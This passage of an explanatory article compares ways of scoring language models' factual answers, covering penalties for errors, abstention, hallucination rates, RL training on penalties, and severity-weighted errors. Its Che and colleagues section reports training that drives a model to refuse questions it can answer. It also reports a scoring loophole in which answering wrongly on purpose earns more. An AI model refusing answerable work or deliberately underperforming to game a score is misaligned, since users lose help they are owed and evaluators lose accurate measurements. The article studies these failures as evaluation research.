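For every 100 questions, o4-mini attempts 51 more than the newer model and gets 2 more right and 49 more wrong. Hardly anyone would want that trade, so the reversal doesn't depend on a contentious choice of penalty. The table also shows that the newer model is a poor source for questions like these. Its score falls below zero once *L* passes 0.85, and a user who thinks one error cancels one right answer would do slightly better with the program that always declines.

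OpenAI chose this pair to illustrate its argument, and the comparison favors its newer product. That doesn't affect the arithmetic, but one selected pair can't show how often penalties change rankings.

### Four companies' models

The baseline of a prompting experiment by Kalai and colleagues gives a less selective comparison. In February 2026 they put the SimpleQA questions to one model from each of four companies, using default settings and without saying how they would score the replies. They asked each question twice and averaged the results. The paper gives each model's accuracy and its score at *L* = 1, and subtracting the score from the accuracy gives the error rate. The abstention rates and the scores at *L* = 3 below are calculated from the same figures, with some rounding error.

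| | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstention rate | Score at *L* = 1 | Score at *L* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.43 | −0.13 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.83 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.07 | −0.53 |

Claude Opus 4.5 ranks last on accuracy, by 12 points, but second at *L* = 1. It overtakes Grok 4 at a penalty of about 0.7 and GPT-5 at about 0.9 because it declined a third of the questions, while the other two attempted nearly all of them.

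Gemini 3 Pro stays first at every penalty because it had the highest accuracy and the lowest error rate of the four models, even though it hardly ever declined to answer. A penalty favours caution only among systems with similar knowledge, since a large enough advantage in knowledge outweighs it. The authors warn that this was not designed as a controlled comparison of the models (they did not adjust for cost, for example), and all four companies have since released newer ones. The results are still useful for demonstrating the scoring rules, because the same replies produce both rankings.

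Two of the six possible pairs among these models change order as the penalty rises from zero. This count proves little, because any two systems with different error rates score the same at some penalty, and a search across a large leaderboard is bound to find pairs for which that penalty is positive. A reversal matters to a user only if it happens at or below a penalty that user would accept, so one at *L* = 40 would matter to very few people. Both reversals here happen below 1, which is low for most uses in which errors do harm.

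### The net score and AA-Omniscience

Some evaluators now penalize errors in their original scoring. The "net score" that Kalai and colleagues discuss, which sets *L* at 1, comes from the system card, or technical report, that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6.

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, uses the same penalty. Its index is the share of questions answered correctly minus the share answered wrongly, multiplied by 100:

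index = 100 × (*C* − *W*)/*N*

The score runs from −100 for a system that gets everything wrong to 100 for one that gets everything right, and a system that declines every question scores 0. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 33 of the more than 36 leading models in the 2025 results scored below zero, meaning that each gave more wrong answers than right ones. Ranked by accuracy, any of those models that got at least one question right would have beaten a system that always declines.

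The 50% threshold that both measures imply is a sensible default for casual use but too lenient for a pharmacy. Like accuracy, both measures can also give the same score to systems that behave very differently. GPT-5's score of 0.05 in the table above comes from 49 right answers and 44 wrong ones per 100 questions. A system that gave 5 right answers and declined the other 95 would score the same. GPT-5 is far more useful than that system to somebody who can check the answers, and far less useful to somebody who can't.

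### Three denominators for a hallucination rate

To show more of this behaviour, Artificial Analysis publishes a separate hallucination rate alongside the index. It divides wrong answers by all the replies that were not correct:

hallucination rate = *W*/(*W* + *A*)

The rate measures how often a system gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it fails to give the right one. A system's knowledge affects the rate only indirectly, by determining how many questions are in the denominator. OpenAI uses "rate of hallucination" to mean the error rate. A third version divides wrong answers by the number of questions the system attempted. The three versions give the following results for the four models' SimpleQA replies.

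| Wrong answers as a share of | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all questions, *W*/*N* | 28% | 44% | 47% | 30% |
| questions attempted, *W*/(*C* + *W*) | 28% | 47% | 49% | 45% |
| replies that were not correct, *W*/(*W* + *A*) | 97% | 86% | 92% | 48% |

Gemini 3 Pro is best on the first two rows and worst on the third, which shows how a model can lead a leaderboard on accuracy and still have a very high hallucination rate on the same test. It failed to answer only 29% of the questions correctly, but it gave a wrong answer to nearly all of those. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 63% and declined about half of them. A user who asked each model 100 such questions would get roughly the same number of false answers, 28 from Gemini and 30 from Claude.

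The rate in the third row favours systems that decline readily, whatever they know. A program that always declines scores 0%, while one that answers 99 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the last scores 100%. The rate partly reflects how honest a system is when it doesn't know the answer, and it may be the most relevant of the three for a user who asks mostly unanswerable questions. But it is badly misleading if read as the chance that an answer is false, which was 28% for Gemini 3 Pro.

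### Scoring the probabilities behind the answers

The Distributional Correctness Score, whose formula appears in the previous section, penalizes the probabilities a model gives to every option instead of its final answer. Burns tested it on six open models, all small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. He added an "I don't know" option to the questions in 12 existing multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the probability each model gave to each option. He weighted right and wrong answers equally, so a model that gives no probability to "I don't know" scores above zero only if it gives the right answer more than half the probability.

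On six of the 12 benchmarks, all six models had a negative average. The best result was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The same model's accuracy on MMLU was 67.8%. Burns concludes that the models have a significant tendency to hallucinate.

The number of options on each test explains part of this pattern. Burns's proof implies that if a model has no knowledge and never abstains, its expected score on a question with *k* options is at most (2 − *k*)/*k*, which is 0 with two options and −0.5 with four.

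| Benchmark | Options | Score for blind guessing | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 2 | 0 | 0.00 to 0.03 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 2 | 0 | 0.01 to 0.10 |
| HellaSwag (finishing a text) | 4 | −0.50 | −0.37 to −0.19 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 4 | −0.50 | −0.34 to 0.19 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 10 | −0.80 | −0.62 to −0.35 |

Every model beat blind guessing by a wide margin on HellaSwag and barely beat it on PIQA, yet the negative scores are on HellaSwag. A negative score means that the model would have done better to put all its probability on "I don't know", but not that it is more prone to hallucinate on that test than on one where it scored slightly above zero.

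The score favours models that put probability on "I don't know", whether or not that uncertainty is justified. DialoGPT-Medium, a very small chatbot trained on Reddit conversations, had the worst average of the six models but came first on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It scored −0.22, while the others scored between −0.39 and −0.45. A model that put a third of its probability on "I don't know" for every question and divided the rest evenly among four options would also get −0.22. DialoGPT may therefore have come first more because it responded to every question in much the same way than because it could identify the ones it was likely to get wrong.

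Something similar may have happened with Llama 3.2 3B, which had an accuracy of exactly 0% on COPA but a slightly positive score under Burns's formula. COPA has only two real options, so the model most likely preferred "I don't know" every time. Burns thinks the model scored zero because it didn't understand the format, and he considers it a strength of his score that it still detects some knowledge in the model's probabilities.

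Burns also compared his score with a plain penalty of *L* = 1 on each model's top choice. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, Mistral 7B scored about 0 under the plain penalty and DeepSeek's 8B model scored −0.31. They scored −0.34 and −0.44 under Burns's formula. Most of Mistral's advantage disappeared because it still assigned substantial probability to false answers, even where its top choice incurred no penalty. Burns works for Aleph Alpha, whose model had the second-best average of the six, behind Mistral. The results come from small models, so they are weak evidence about the large ones that lead public rankings.

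### Replies given under another rule

All of these recalculations assume that the models would have responded the same way under different scoring. Kalai and colleagues have evidence that this is sometimes false. They reran o4-mini and a newer model, which the paper calls GPT-5-mini, on SimpleQA with a note added to each question that only correct answers would earn credit and that the model should guess if unsure.

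| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring not stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the note, o4-mini leads on accuracy by 4.6 points. With it, GPT-5-mini leads by 1.6 points, and the paper's statistical test indicates that neither gap is likely to be due to chance. The lead o4-mini had without the note came from its willingness to guess, and it disappeared when both models were guessing. GPT-5-mini then also had the lower error rate, so no penalty for errors would put o4-mini ahead.

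The second run also suggests how good GPT-5-mini's abstentions were. When told to guess, it attempted about 62 more questions in every 100 and gave about 6 more right answers and 56 more wrong ones. If its other replies stayed much the same, it got about 9% of the extra questions right. By the threshold rule, declining those questions was the better choice at any penalty above roughly 0.1.

Re-scoring at high penalties probably has the opposite bias. At *L* = 3, o4-mini scored −2.01, but nobody had told it that errors would be penalized. If it had been told, it might have declined more questions and lost fewer points, as the four larger models mostly did when Kalai and colleagues stated a penalty. Even an instruction to decline every question would raise its score to zero. A re-scored ranking can therefore place a system low for a habit that one sentence in the prompt would change, even though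 such a habit is much easier to fix than a lack of knowledge.

Unprompted replies are still worth examining because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a test that doesn't mention one is closer to ordinary use. For someone who types a question into a chatbot and relies on the reply, the re-scored table is a fair guide to how these models behave by default on this kind of question. It is a weaker guide for a company that can write its own instructions, and weaker still as a prediction of how rankings would look if leaderboards adopted a penalty, because developers would then have a reason to train their models differently. The models in today's published results were built while most of the prominent leaderboards did not penalize wrong answers.

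## Experiments that put a price on errors, in the prompt and in training

To find out how models behave when they know the penalty, researchers have stated it in the prompt and trained models on it.

Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if it states how the grader will score wrong answers and abstentions, and "closed rubric" if it doesn't. An open rubric can encourage guessing as easily as caution. For example, in *SimpleQA Verified*, the research organisation Epoch AI gives models questions from Google's revised version of SimpleQA, with a note that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test" and promises no penalty for errors. This open rubric, with *L* at zero, measures how much a model can recall when it attempts every question. That differs somewhat from SimpleQA's original aim. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes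 the ideal model as one that gets as many questions right as possible and doesn't attempt those it isn't confident about.

### Four frontier models and a stated penalty

Kalai and colleagues designed their experiment around a developer deciding whether to adopt a method that reduces false answers. They asked whether adopting it would raise or lower the benchmark score.

In their method, the model answers the question twice, independently, then sees both answers and judges whether they agree. If they do, the first answer stands, and if they don't, the reply becomes "I don't know". The idea is that a model which has learned a date will usually give it both times, while a model that makes one up will often produce two different dates.

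They tried this on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions with the four models from the previous section. The table gives each model's results under a closed rubric, before and after adding the double check. Each error rate is again the accuracy minus the score at *L* = 1.

| Closed rubric | Accuracy | Error rate | Score at *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.43 → 0.52 |
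| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.44 → 0.14 | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.47 → 0.15 | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.30 → 0.20 | 0.07 → 0.14 |

For every 100 questions, the double check removed about 7 of GPT-5's right answers and about 30 of its wrong ones. Most users would accept that trade, but the check lowers accuracy for all four models, so a developer who adopted it would drop down an accuracy leaderboard. With a small penalty for wrong answers, the check raises a model's score instead. The penalty, *L*, has to exceed about 0.2 for GPT-5, 0.3 for Claude, 0.4 for Grok and 0.5 for Gemini.

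The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question, offering 0%, 50%, 75% or 90% credit for an abstention, equivalent to setting *L* at 0, 1, 3 or 9. With the rule stated, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero.

| Open rubric | Score at *L* = 0 | Score at *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
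| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The result at *L* = 0 needs careful interpretation because it used a different check. Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. Such a check would probably raise ordinary accuracy under a closed rubric too. At higher penalties, the abstention check already helped under a closed rubric, so the experiment is better evidence for penalizing errors than for announcing the penalty.

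Announcing the penalty did change how the models compared. Without the double check, stating *L* = 1 raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18, while Claude Opus 4.5 rose only from 0.07 to 0.14 and fell from second place to last. Its default caution was no longer an advantage once all four models were told about the penalty.

At *L* = 3 and *L* = 9, every model without the check scored below zero, so each would have done better to decline every question. A score below zero at *L* = 3 means the model gave fewer than three right answers for each wrong one, even though it was instructed to answer only if it was at least 75% likely to be right. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence, meaning that the models overrate their chance of being right. The scores would look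 the same if a model estimated its chances fairly well but failed to compare them with the threshold.

Three of the four authors have worked for OpenAI, which made one of the models tested. The paper by Kalai and colleagues lists that model as GPT-5, but a copy of the guide to their code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, lists GPT-5.2. Both give the same total cost, $2,778.56, so they appear to describe the same runs, and it is unclear which model was used. The uncertainty matters for comparing GPT-5 with its rivals but hardly affects the finding about the double check, which held for all four models.

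### Whether models follow the number

Moon, an independent researcher, tested whether models apply the stated threshold at all. The main experiment used three versions of each of four small open models (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3), taken from successive stages of training. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters and answered short factual questions from two public collections, TriviaQA and PopQA.

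Moon stated the threshold in Kalai and colleagues' wording. In some runs, Moon also added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" to the prompt. The table shows how often the models abstained on the same 500 questions.

| Share of questions declined | No rule stated | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 small models, without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
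| 12 small models, with the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), without the line | 6% | 17% | 16% | 14% |
| Phi-4, with the line | 18% | 38% | 40% | 41% |

At *t* = 0.75, the extra line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the penalty for an error from 1 point to 9. The abstention rate fell slightly, by 0.8 percentage points, with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although the higher penalty should have raised it.

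The 91% mostly reflects the models' reaction to being offered a particular phrase, rather than to the scoring rule. The line offering that phrase raised abstention from 4% to 54% even when the prompt stated no rule. Other changes of wording also mattered more than the threshold. At *t* = 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%, and a line that permitted abstention without mentioning a threshold produced 55%.

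Abstention had little room to rise above 93%, so the near-zero change is weaker evidence than it seems. Phi-4 and three other models had more room to rise. Their abstention rates with the line stayed between 38% and 66%, and raising the threshold still moved them by at most 3.4 points.

Moon also checked whether a model's decisions on the same question were consistent across thresholds. A model following the rule would decline at *t* = 0.5 only if it estimated its chance of being right at below 50%, and answer at *t* = 0.9 only if it estimated that chance at above 90%, so no fixed estimate could lead it to do both. Without the "I abstain" line, the 12 models made such contradictory decisions on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one model did so on 40%. A contradiction doesn't prove that a model ignored the rule, because the stated threshold might itself have changed the model's estimate.

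Passing the check proves even less, because a model that declines everything never contradicts itself. With the line in place, contradictions fell to between 0.2% and 7.6% of questions, mainly because the models declined nearly everything. Moon points out that such a model could be following the rule with very low confidence in its answers. For example, the final version of OLMo 3 would have had to put its chance of being right below 50% on 483 of the 500 questions. Those estimates would have been much too low, since it got 32% of those questions right when told to answer.

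In one experiment, Moon showed each model its own earlier answer, the probability that the answer was correct, and the threshold, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The model only had to compare two numbers, without estimating its own accuracy. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 models averaged 0.037. They scored 0.18 on an abstract version with no question attached. Qwen3-14B, a somewhat larger model, scored 0.46 with a question attached, but its abstentions in the ordinary test barely changed with the threshold.

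Moon also tried having a separate program apply the threshold instead of the models. Each model answered every question and gave a probability that its answer was right. The program corrected those probabilities using questions with known answers, then released only the answers whose corrected probability was above the threshold. At *t* = 0.5, it released answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those were right. When the models decided for themselves with the "I abstain" line, they answered only 7% of the questions and got 82% of those right. On the penalty scale, the program scored 0.18 points per question, while the models scored only 0.05 because they declined so many questions.

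The program's advantage in that test depended on corrections that came from the same set of questions. When Moon fitted the corrections on TriviaQA and applied them to PopQA at *t* = 0.75, the program released too many answers and scored worse than it would have by declining every question.

### How far Moon's results reach

The largest models in Moon's study had 32 billion parameters, and frontier models may well behave differently. On a sample from SimpleQA Verified, the final versions of the four small models scored below zero at *t* = 0.75 and 0.9, as the frontier models had on SimpleQA. The frontier models mostly abstained more at the higher threshold, but none of the small models did so detectably. Size seems to help in other ways too. The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 scored 0.33 at *L* = 3 on the main questions, while all 12 small models scored below zero.

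Moon fixed the main hypotheses and tests before the main run, but kept the plan private instead of registering it publicly. An outside timestamp confirms only that the plan existed before grading began. By then the models had already produced some of their output, including the replies to the test with stated probabilities, so readers have to trust Moon's account of the order of events. This would be a serious problem for a marginal result, but it matters less here because a difference between 71 points and less than 1 would be hard to create by choosing a convenient analysis. Other people can also rerun the test on the same public models.

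Moon reviews several other experiments, most of which found that models responded weakly or unevenly to stated stakes. Wu and colleagues (2025) gave frontier models multiple-choice questions with stated rewards and penalties. The models refused more as the penalty grew but did not always make the choices that would have earned the most points. They did better when asked for the answer, their confidence and the expected score in separate steps. In RiskEval, a 2026 test by Wang and colleagues, models abstained at nearly the same rate across penalties. Kumaran and colleagues (2026) found that large models abstained more when told to use a higher confidence threshold for answering, but GPT-4o declined 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%, when it should have answered nearly any question it had a reasonable guess at.

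I-CALM (Zong et al., 2026) found that models were far more sensitive to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for an error. A reward and a penalty can express the same threshold, so a model that followed the rule would treat them the same way. Moon's models hardly reacted to the size of the reward either. Moon suggests that both results make sense if models respond to whether abstaining earns anything but little to how much. Kim and Jung (2026) similarly found that telling models to abstain changed their behaviour more than the size of the penalty did.

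Frontier models tend to become more cautious when the stated stakes rise, but none of these studies found a model that reliably answered above the threshold and declined below it. To test for that, an evaluator needs to vary the threshold and look at which questions the model declines each time, because a single abstention rate can't show it.

### How training on penalties can fail

If a prompt isn't enough, a developer might train the model on the penalty directly. In reinforcement learning, the model produces replies, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Che and colleagues show how using the penalty score as the reward can teach a model to refuse everything instead of teaching it the threshold rule.

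Suppose a model starts by answering nearly every question. It has a 90% chance of being right on the easy half of the questions and a 20% chance on the hard half. If *L* is 4.5, the threshold is about 0.82. On average, answering an easy question earns 0.45 points and answering a hard one loses 3.4. The possible policies score as follows.

| Policy | Average score per question |
|---|---|
| Answer everything | −1.48 |
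| Decline everything | 0 |
| Answer only the easy questions | 0.23 |

The best policy is to answer only the easy questions, but training may not produce it. The hard questions push the model towards declining with a force of 3.4, while the easy ones push it towards answering with a force of only 0.45. If the model had separate parameters for each question, it would learn the best policy. A real model uses the same parameters for every question, so the stronger push can make it less likely to answer the easy questions as well as the hard ones.

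The easy questions ought to pull it back later, but by then the pull is too weak. Let *g* be the model's probability of answering a question and *m* the average score of an answer. The push that training applies to the setting behind *g* is proportional to

*g*(1 − *g*) × *m*

*g*(1 − *g*) falls from 0.25 when the model answers half the time to about 0.001, or 250 times smaller, when it answers one time in a thousand. It shrinks because a model that rarely answers gets little evidence that its answers would be right.

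As a safeguard, developers normally include a term in the training score that penalizes the model for drifting too far from its starting version. Che and colleagues prove that the usual form of this penalty contains the same factor, *g*(1 − *g*). Its effect is strong while the model still answers often, but it weakens along with the reward as the model answers less, which is when correction is most needed.

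Meanwhile, the average reward keeps improving. In the example it rises from −1.48 towards 0, quickly at first and then more slowly, and a developer who watched only that curve would think the training was working. The problem would be obvious from the abstention rate.

In the class of models Che and colleagues analyse, the collapse happens only if three conditions all hold: answering everything loses points on average, the model's willingness to answer is partly shared across questions, and abstaining is one of the actions the model learns to choose.

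They also trained real models, starting with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. They made the model begin each reply by choosing to answer or refuse, so they could measure its exact probability of answering. On 500 questions it was good at, its median probability of answering fell from essentially 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. The model could still answer these questions correctly, getting 94% to 97% right when forced to answer. The same thing happened in all three runs. When the researchers repeated the training without the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering, which is good evidence that this signal had made it refuse the easy ones.

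In a single run, a larger model with 7 billion parameters also collapsed within ten steps. It stayed collapsed for roughly 6,000 steps, then recovered, and by the end it was again answering most of its good questions. The collapse is not always permanent, but few developers would keep training through thousands of steps with no apparent change.

### How a penalty of 9 becomes a penalty of 1

Group normalisation, a common way of processing rewards, causes another problem. The training program samples a group of replies to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. This keeps the size of the updates stable across questions.

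If 15 of the 16 replies in a group are abstentions, each gets a reward of 0. If the remaining reply is correct, its reward is 1, which becomes +3.87 after normalisation. If it is wrong and *L* is 9, its reward is −9, which becomes −3.87. The larger penalty makes the spread of rewards nine times larger, and normalisation divides by that spread, so the size of the penalty cancels out. When only one of *G* replies is an answer, its normalised reward is always plus or minus √(*G* − 1), whatever the penalty.

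The model then learns from an effective penalty of 1, with a threshold of 50%. A developer who set *L* at 4.5 meant the model to answer only above 82%, but training here also rewards answers between 50% and 82%, which the stated rule would penalize. Che and colleagues confirmed the effect by exact calculation and by training a very small decision-making component on top of a frozen model, at penalties of 1, 4 and 9. The effect arises only when answers are rare. It can't have caused the collapse of the full-model runs described above, because they used a different method without this normalisation.

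A group of replies that all earn the same reward, such as one made up entirely of abstentions, teaches the model nothing. Some training programs discard these groups and sample new ones. Che and colleagues show that this leaves the average push per sampled reply unchanged, because the program has to sample many more replies to find each useful group.

### Training confidence instead of abstention

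Che and colleagues address this problem by training the model without the option to abstain. As described earlier, the model answers every question and reports its confidence, and the threshold for abstaining applies only when the model is in use. Because the model can't drift towards refusing during training, the learning signal doesn't fade in the same way.

Che and colleagues add a bonus for right answers to the Brier score, and it has to be large enough that the model can't score higher by answering wrongly on purpose. Consider a question that the model has a 30% chance of getting right. With no bonus, giving its best answer and reporting 30% confidence earns an average of 0.79 (scoring 1 minus the squared error), while giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0% earns a perfect 1. Training on the Brier score alone could therefore make the model worse at hard questions.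 With a bonus of 2 points for a right answer, the best answer earns an average of 1.39 and the deliberately wrong one still earns 1. Che and colleagues prove that with any bonus above 1 point, a higher chance of being right always raises the average score.

In simulations where the model had a good internal signal of which questions were easy, the best possible policy answered 47% of questions. Training on the penalty produced a model that answered none, while training on confidence reports produced one that earned 97% of the best policy's score. In the real 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of right answers also rose, from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions on which its confidence cleared the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. The 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy.

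These numbers are encouraging, but the test was narrow. Both models belong to the same family and answered only short factual questions, and the researchers chose a mixture of questions on which answering everything would lose points. They also used a small added component to read confidence from the model's internal state, and didn't test whether a model could learn to state it in words. That may not work as well, because Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence tracks its commitment to an answer more than the answer's correctness.

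### Training that worked

Other researchers have trained models with rewards for abstaining and avoided the collapse. Che and colleagues discuss two such methods, TruthRL (2025) and TIAR (2026), which reduced hallucination without runaway refusal. Both set the penalty at 1, where group normalisation does no harm because the intended threshold is already 50%. Che and colleagues also think the training questions may have been easy enough that answering all of them earned points on average, in which case their theory predicts no collapse. That is plausible, though they don't demonstrate it. The two successes show that the danger depends heavily on the penalty and the mixture of questions. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) did run into what they call an "abstention trap" while training with such rewards. The work of Damani and colleagues (2025) is closest to the proposed repair. They rewarded right answers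 together with a Brier score on reported confidence, and Che and colleagues count them among the successes of calibration training.

Teaching one model to adjust to any penalty seems harder than teaching it a single level of caution. According to Moon's review, Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) trained separate models for separate penalties, which at high penalties worked better than applying a threshold to the model's confidence afterwards. A single model given the penalty in its prompt responded only weakly to it.

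Moon's own attempt had similar trouble. Moon trained OLMo 3 to answer or abstain correctly at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, then tested it at others. The model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. Adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share of questions it answered at 0.75 from 1% to over 93%, so it had learned to respond to a particular prompt as much as to a threshold. A second version, trained at four thresholds, answered fewer questions as the threshold rose (64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75), but adding the same sentence removed its caution too.

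The method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B than on OLMo. After training on the same two thresholds, Qwen's score at *t* = 0.75, a threshold not used in training, rose from −0.05 to 0.09. This was one run on 500 questions, but it is a reason not to treat the OLMo result as a general limit on what training can do.

### Are stated penalties realistic?

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could therefore learn to withhold uncertain answers when a prompt mentions a threshold but keep guessing in ordinary conversation. An open-rubric leaderboard, which states its scoring rule in the prompt, wouldn't detect this.

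They still argue for stating the rule, because when a rubric hides its penalty, the model has to guess how cautious to be, and a low score may only mean that it assumed a different penalty. Students know whether they are sitting an exam and how wrong answers will be marked, and they guess more in an exam than in everyday life. If the prompt states the rule, evaluators can judge whether the model acted sensibly without deciding how bad an error really is. Testing at several penalties then shows whether the model can adjust.

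This is a good defence of open rubrics as a fair test of control. If a model passes, someone can make it more careful by asking. But finding out how it behaves in ordinary conversation, when nobody asks, requires a separate test with a closed rubric.

Moon's results suggest that the wording needs testing too. If a request for short replies can change a model's abstention rate more than a ninefold increase in the penalty does, a score obtained with one phrasing is weak evidence of the score with another. In a small check, Kalai and colleagues got similar results when they described the rule as a penalty instead of a credit. Their models were much larger than Moon's and may be less sensitive to phrasing, but the check covered only two phrasings.

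Graders also have to decide what counts as an abstention, and the choice can affect results. Many human answers, such as "I would guess 1912", fall between a claim and a refusal, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that these don't fit properly into three categories. When Moon's models saw the rule without the "I abstain" line, the grader treated 20% of their replies as abstentions, but well over a third of those didn't decline in the first sentence. A stricter grader would have counted many of them as attempts.

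Kalai and colleagues suggest that closed rubrics could also measure whether a model recognises for itself when a mistake would be serious, if the hidden penalty were larger for more harmful mistakes. Somebody would first have to decide how serious each mistake is, which they describe as challenging.

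## Studies that grade errors by severity

A single penalty *L* charges the same price for every wrong answer. To charge more for worse mistakes, an evaluator can sort errors into levels of severity, give each level a cost and add up the results:

expected cost per question = Σ *f*ₛ × *c*ₛ

Here *f*ₛ is the share of questions on which the system makes an error of severity *s*, and *c*ₛ is the penalty for one such error.

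Suppose one system makes ten errors on a test, each with a penalty of 1, for a total of 10. Another makes five errors, one with a penalty of 20 and four with a penalty of 1, for a total of 24. An accuracy ranking would put the second system first, even though its errors do more than twice as much damage. *UtilityBench* (2026) makes this argument in general form, with a separate penalty for each wrong answer. Two systems with the same accuracy can have different total penalties, so they can differ in how useful they are.

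The ranking depends less on the exact weight given to a severe error than on chance. The second system does more damage whenever that weight is above 6, so weights of 10 and 100 give the same ranking. But if none of the second system's five errors had been severe, its total would be 5, and if two had been, it would be 43. A severity-weighted score therefore needs a large test, because a few rare errors can decide it.

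### How quickly severe errors thin out

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) looked for such differences among 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 10,000 factual queries in eight fields, including law, biology and finance. The severity scale runs from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. A correct answer gets 0, a wrong middle name 1, the wrong year for a major event 2, an answer built around a wrong central claim 3, and an invented court case stated as fact 4. Two other language models scored each answer, and Wang averaged their scores, adding a third judge if the two scores differed by more than a point.

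Wang summarises each model's errors with a slope borrowed from the study of earthquakes, where small shocks outnumber large ones by a fairly regular factor. If *N*(*m*) is the number of errors of severity *m* or higher, the slope is *b* in

log₁₀ *N*(*m*) = *a* − *b* × *m*

With a slope of 1, the number of errors falls tenfold with each extra point of severity. With a slope of 0.5, it falls only about threefold, so severe errors make up a larger share of the total. The slope doesn't depend on the total number of errors.

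Among the 210 possible pairs of models, Wang found 31 whose error rates were within five points of each other but whose slopes clearly differed. The paper's abstract gives a count of 85, based on "human-consensus scoring". The lower count is safer because the human check that the paper describes covered only 519 answers from 15 models, and the appendix it cites for a much larger set of human scores reports results from the model judges.

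Wang's clearest example compares DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, which both gave wrong answers to about 59% of the queries. Their slopes, 0.66 and 1.12, suggest that DeepSeek's errors were more dangerous, but Wang's counts from a subset of 4,000 queries don't support this. The table converts those counts to errors per 10,000 queries.

| Severity at or above | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
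| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,501 | 694 | 110 | 43 | 5 |
| Ministral-14B | 2,082 | 1,000 | 183 | 43 | 8 |

DeepSeek made no more errors than Ministral at any of these levels, so hardly any way of weighting errors by severity would make it the more harmful of the two. Its errors also dropped off slightly faster between severity levels 1.5 and 2.5. The slopes probably mislead because Wang fits each one only to errors above a cut-off that varies by model. In the full dataset, the cut-off is 0.5 for DeepSeek and 2.5 for Ministral, so the two slopes describe different parts of the scale.

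Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-Small-24B are a better example. Their error rates were 55.8% and 56.4%, but Gemma made 371 errors of severity 3 or higher and Mistral made 41. The margins of error on their slopes overlap, so the slopes don't show a clear difference between them. When Wang compared the counts directly, 58 pairs of models with similar error rates had significantly different numbers of errors at severity 3 or higher. These counts are better evidence than the slopes that models with similar accuracy can differ in how severe their errors are.

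Wang also reports that larger models have lower slopes, with a rank correlation of −0.56 between size and slope across 14 models (−1 would mean that the slope always fell as size rose). But when the same cut-off of 1.5 is used for every model, the correlation becomes +0.84. Wang interprets these results as two real effects, that larger models make fewer small slips and that a higher proportion of their serious errors are fabrications. The highest rates of errors at severity 3 or above still came from two of the smallest models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, with 627 and 529 per 10,000 queries. Four models with 24 to 36 billion parameters each had between 35 and 68.

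The scoring method may have exaggerated that gap. The second judge often failed to return a score for the smaller models' answers, and scored only 95 of 4,000 for one of them. Averaging two scores makes extreme values rarer, so a model with only one judge could appear to make more severe errors.

### From retrieval mistakes to fabrications

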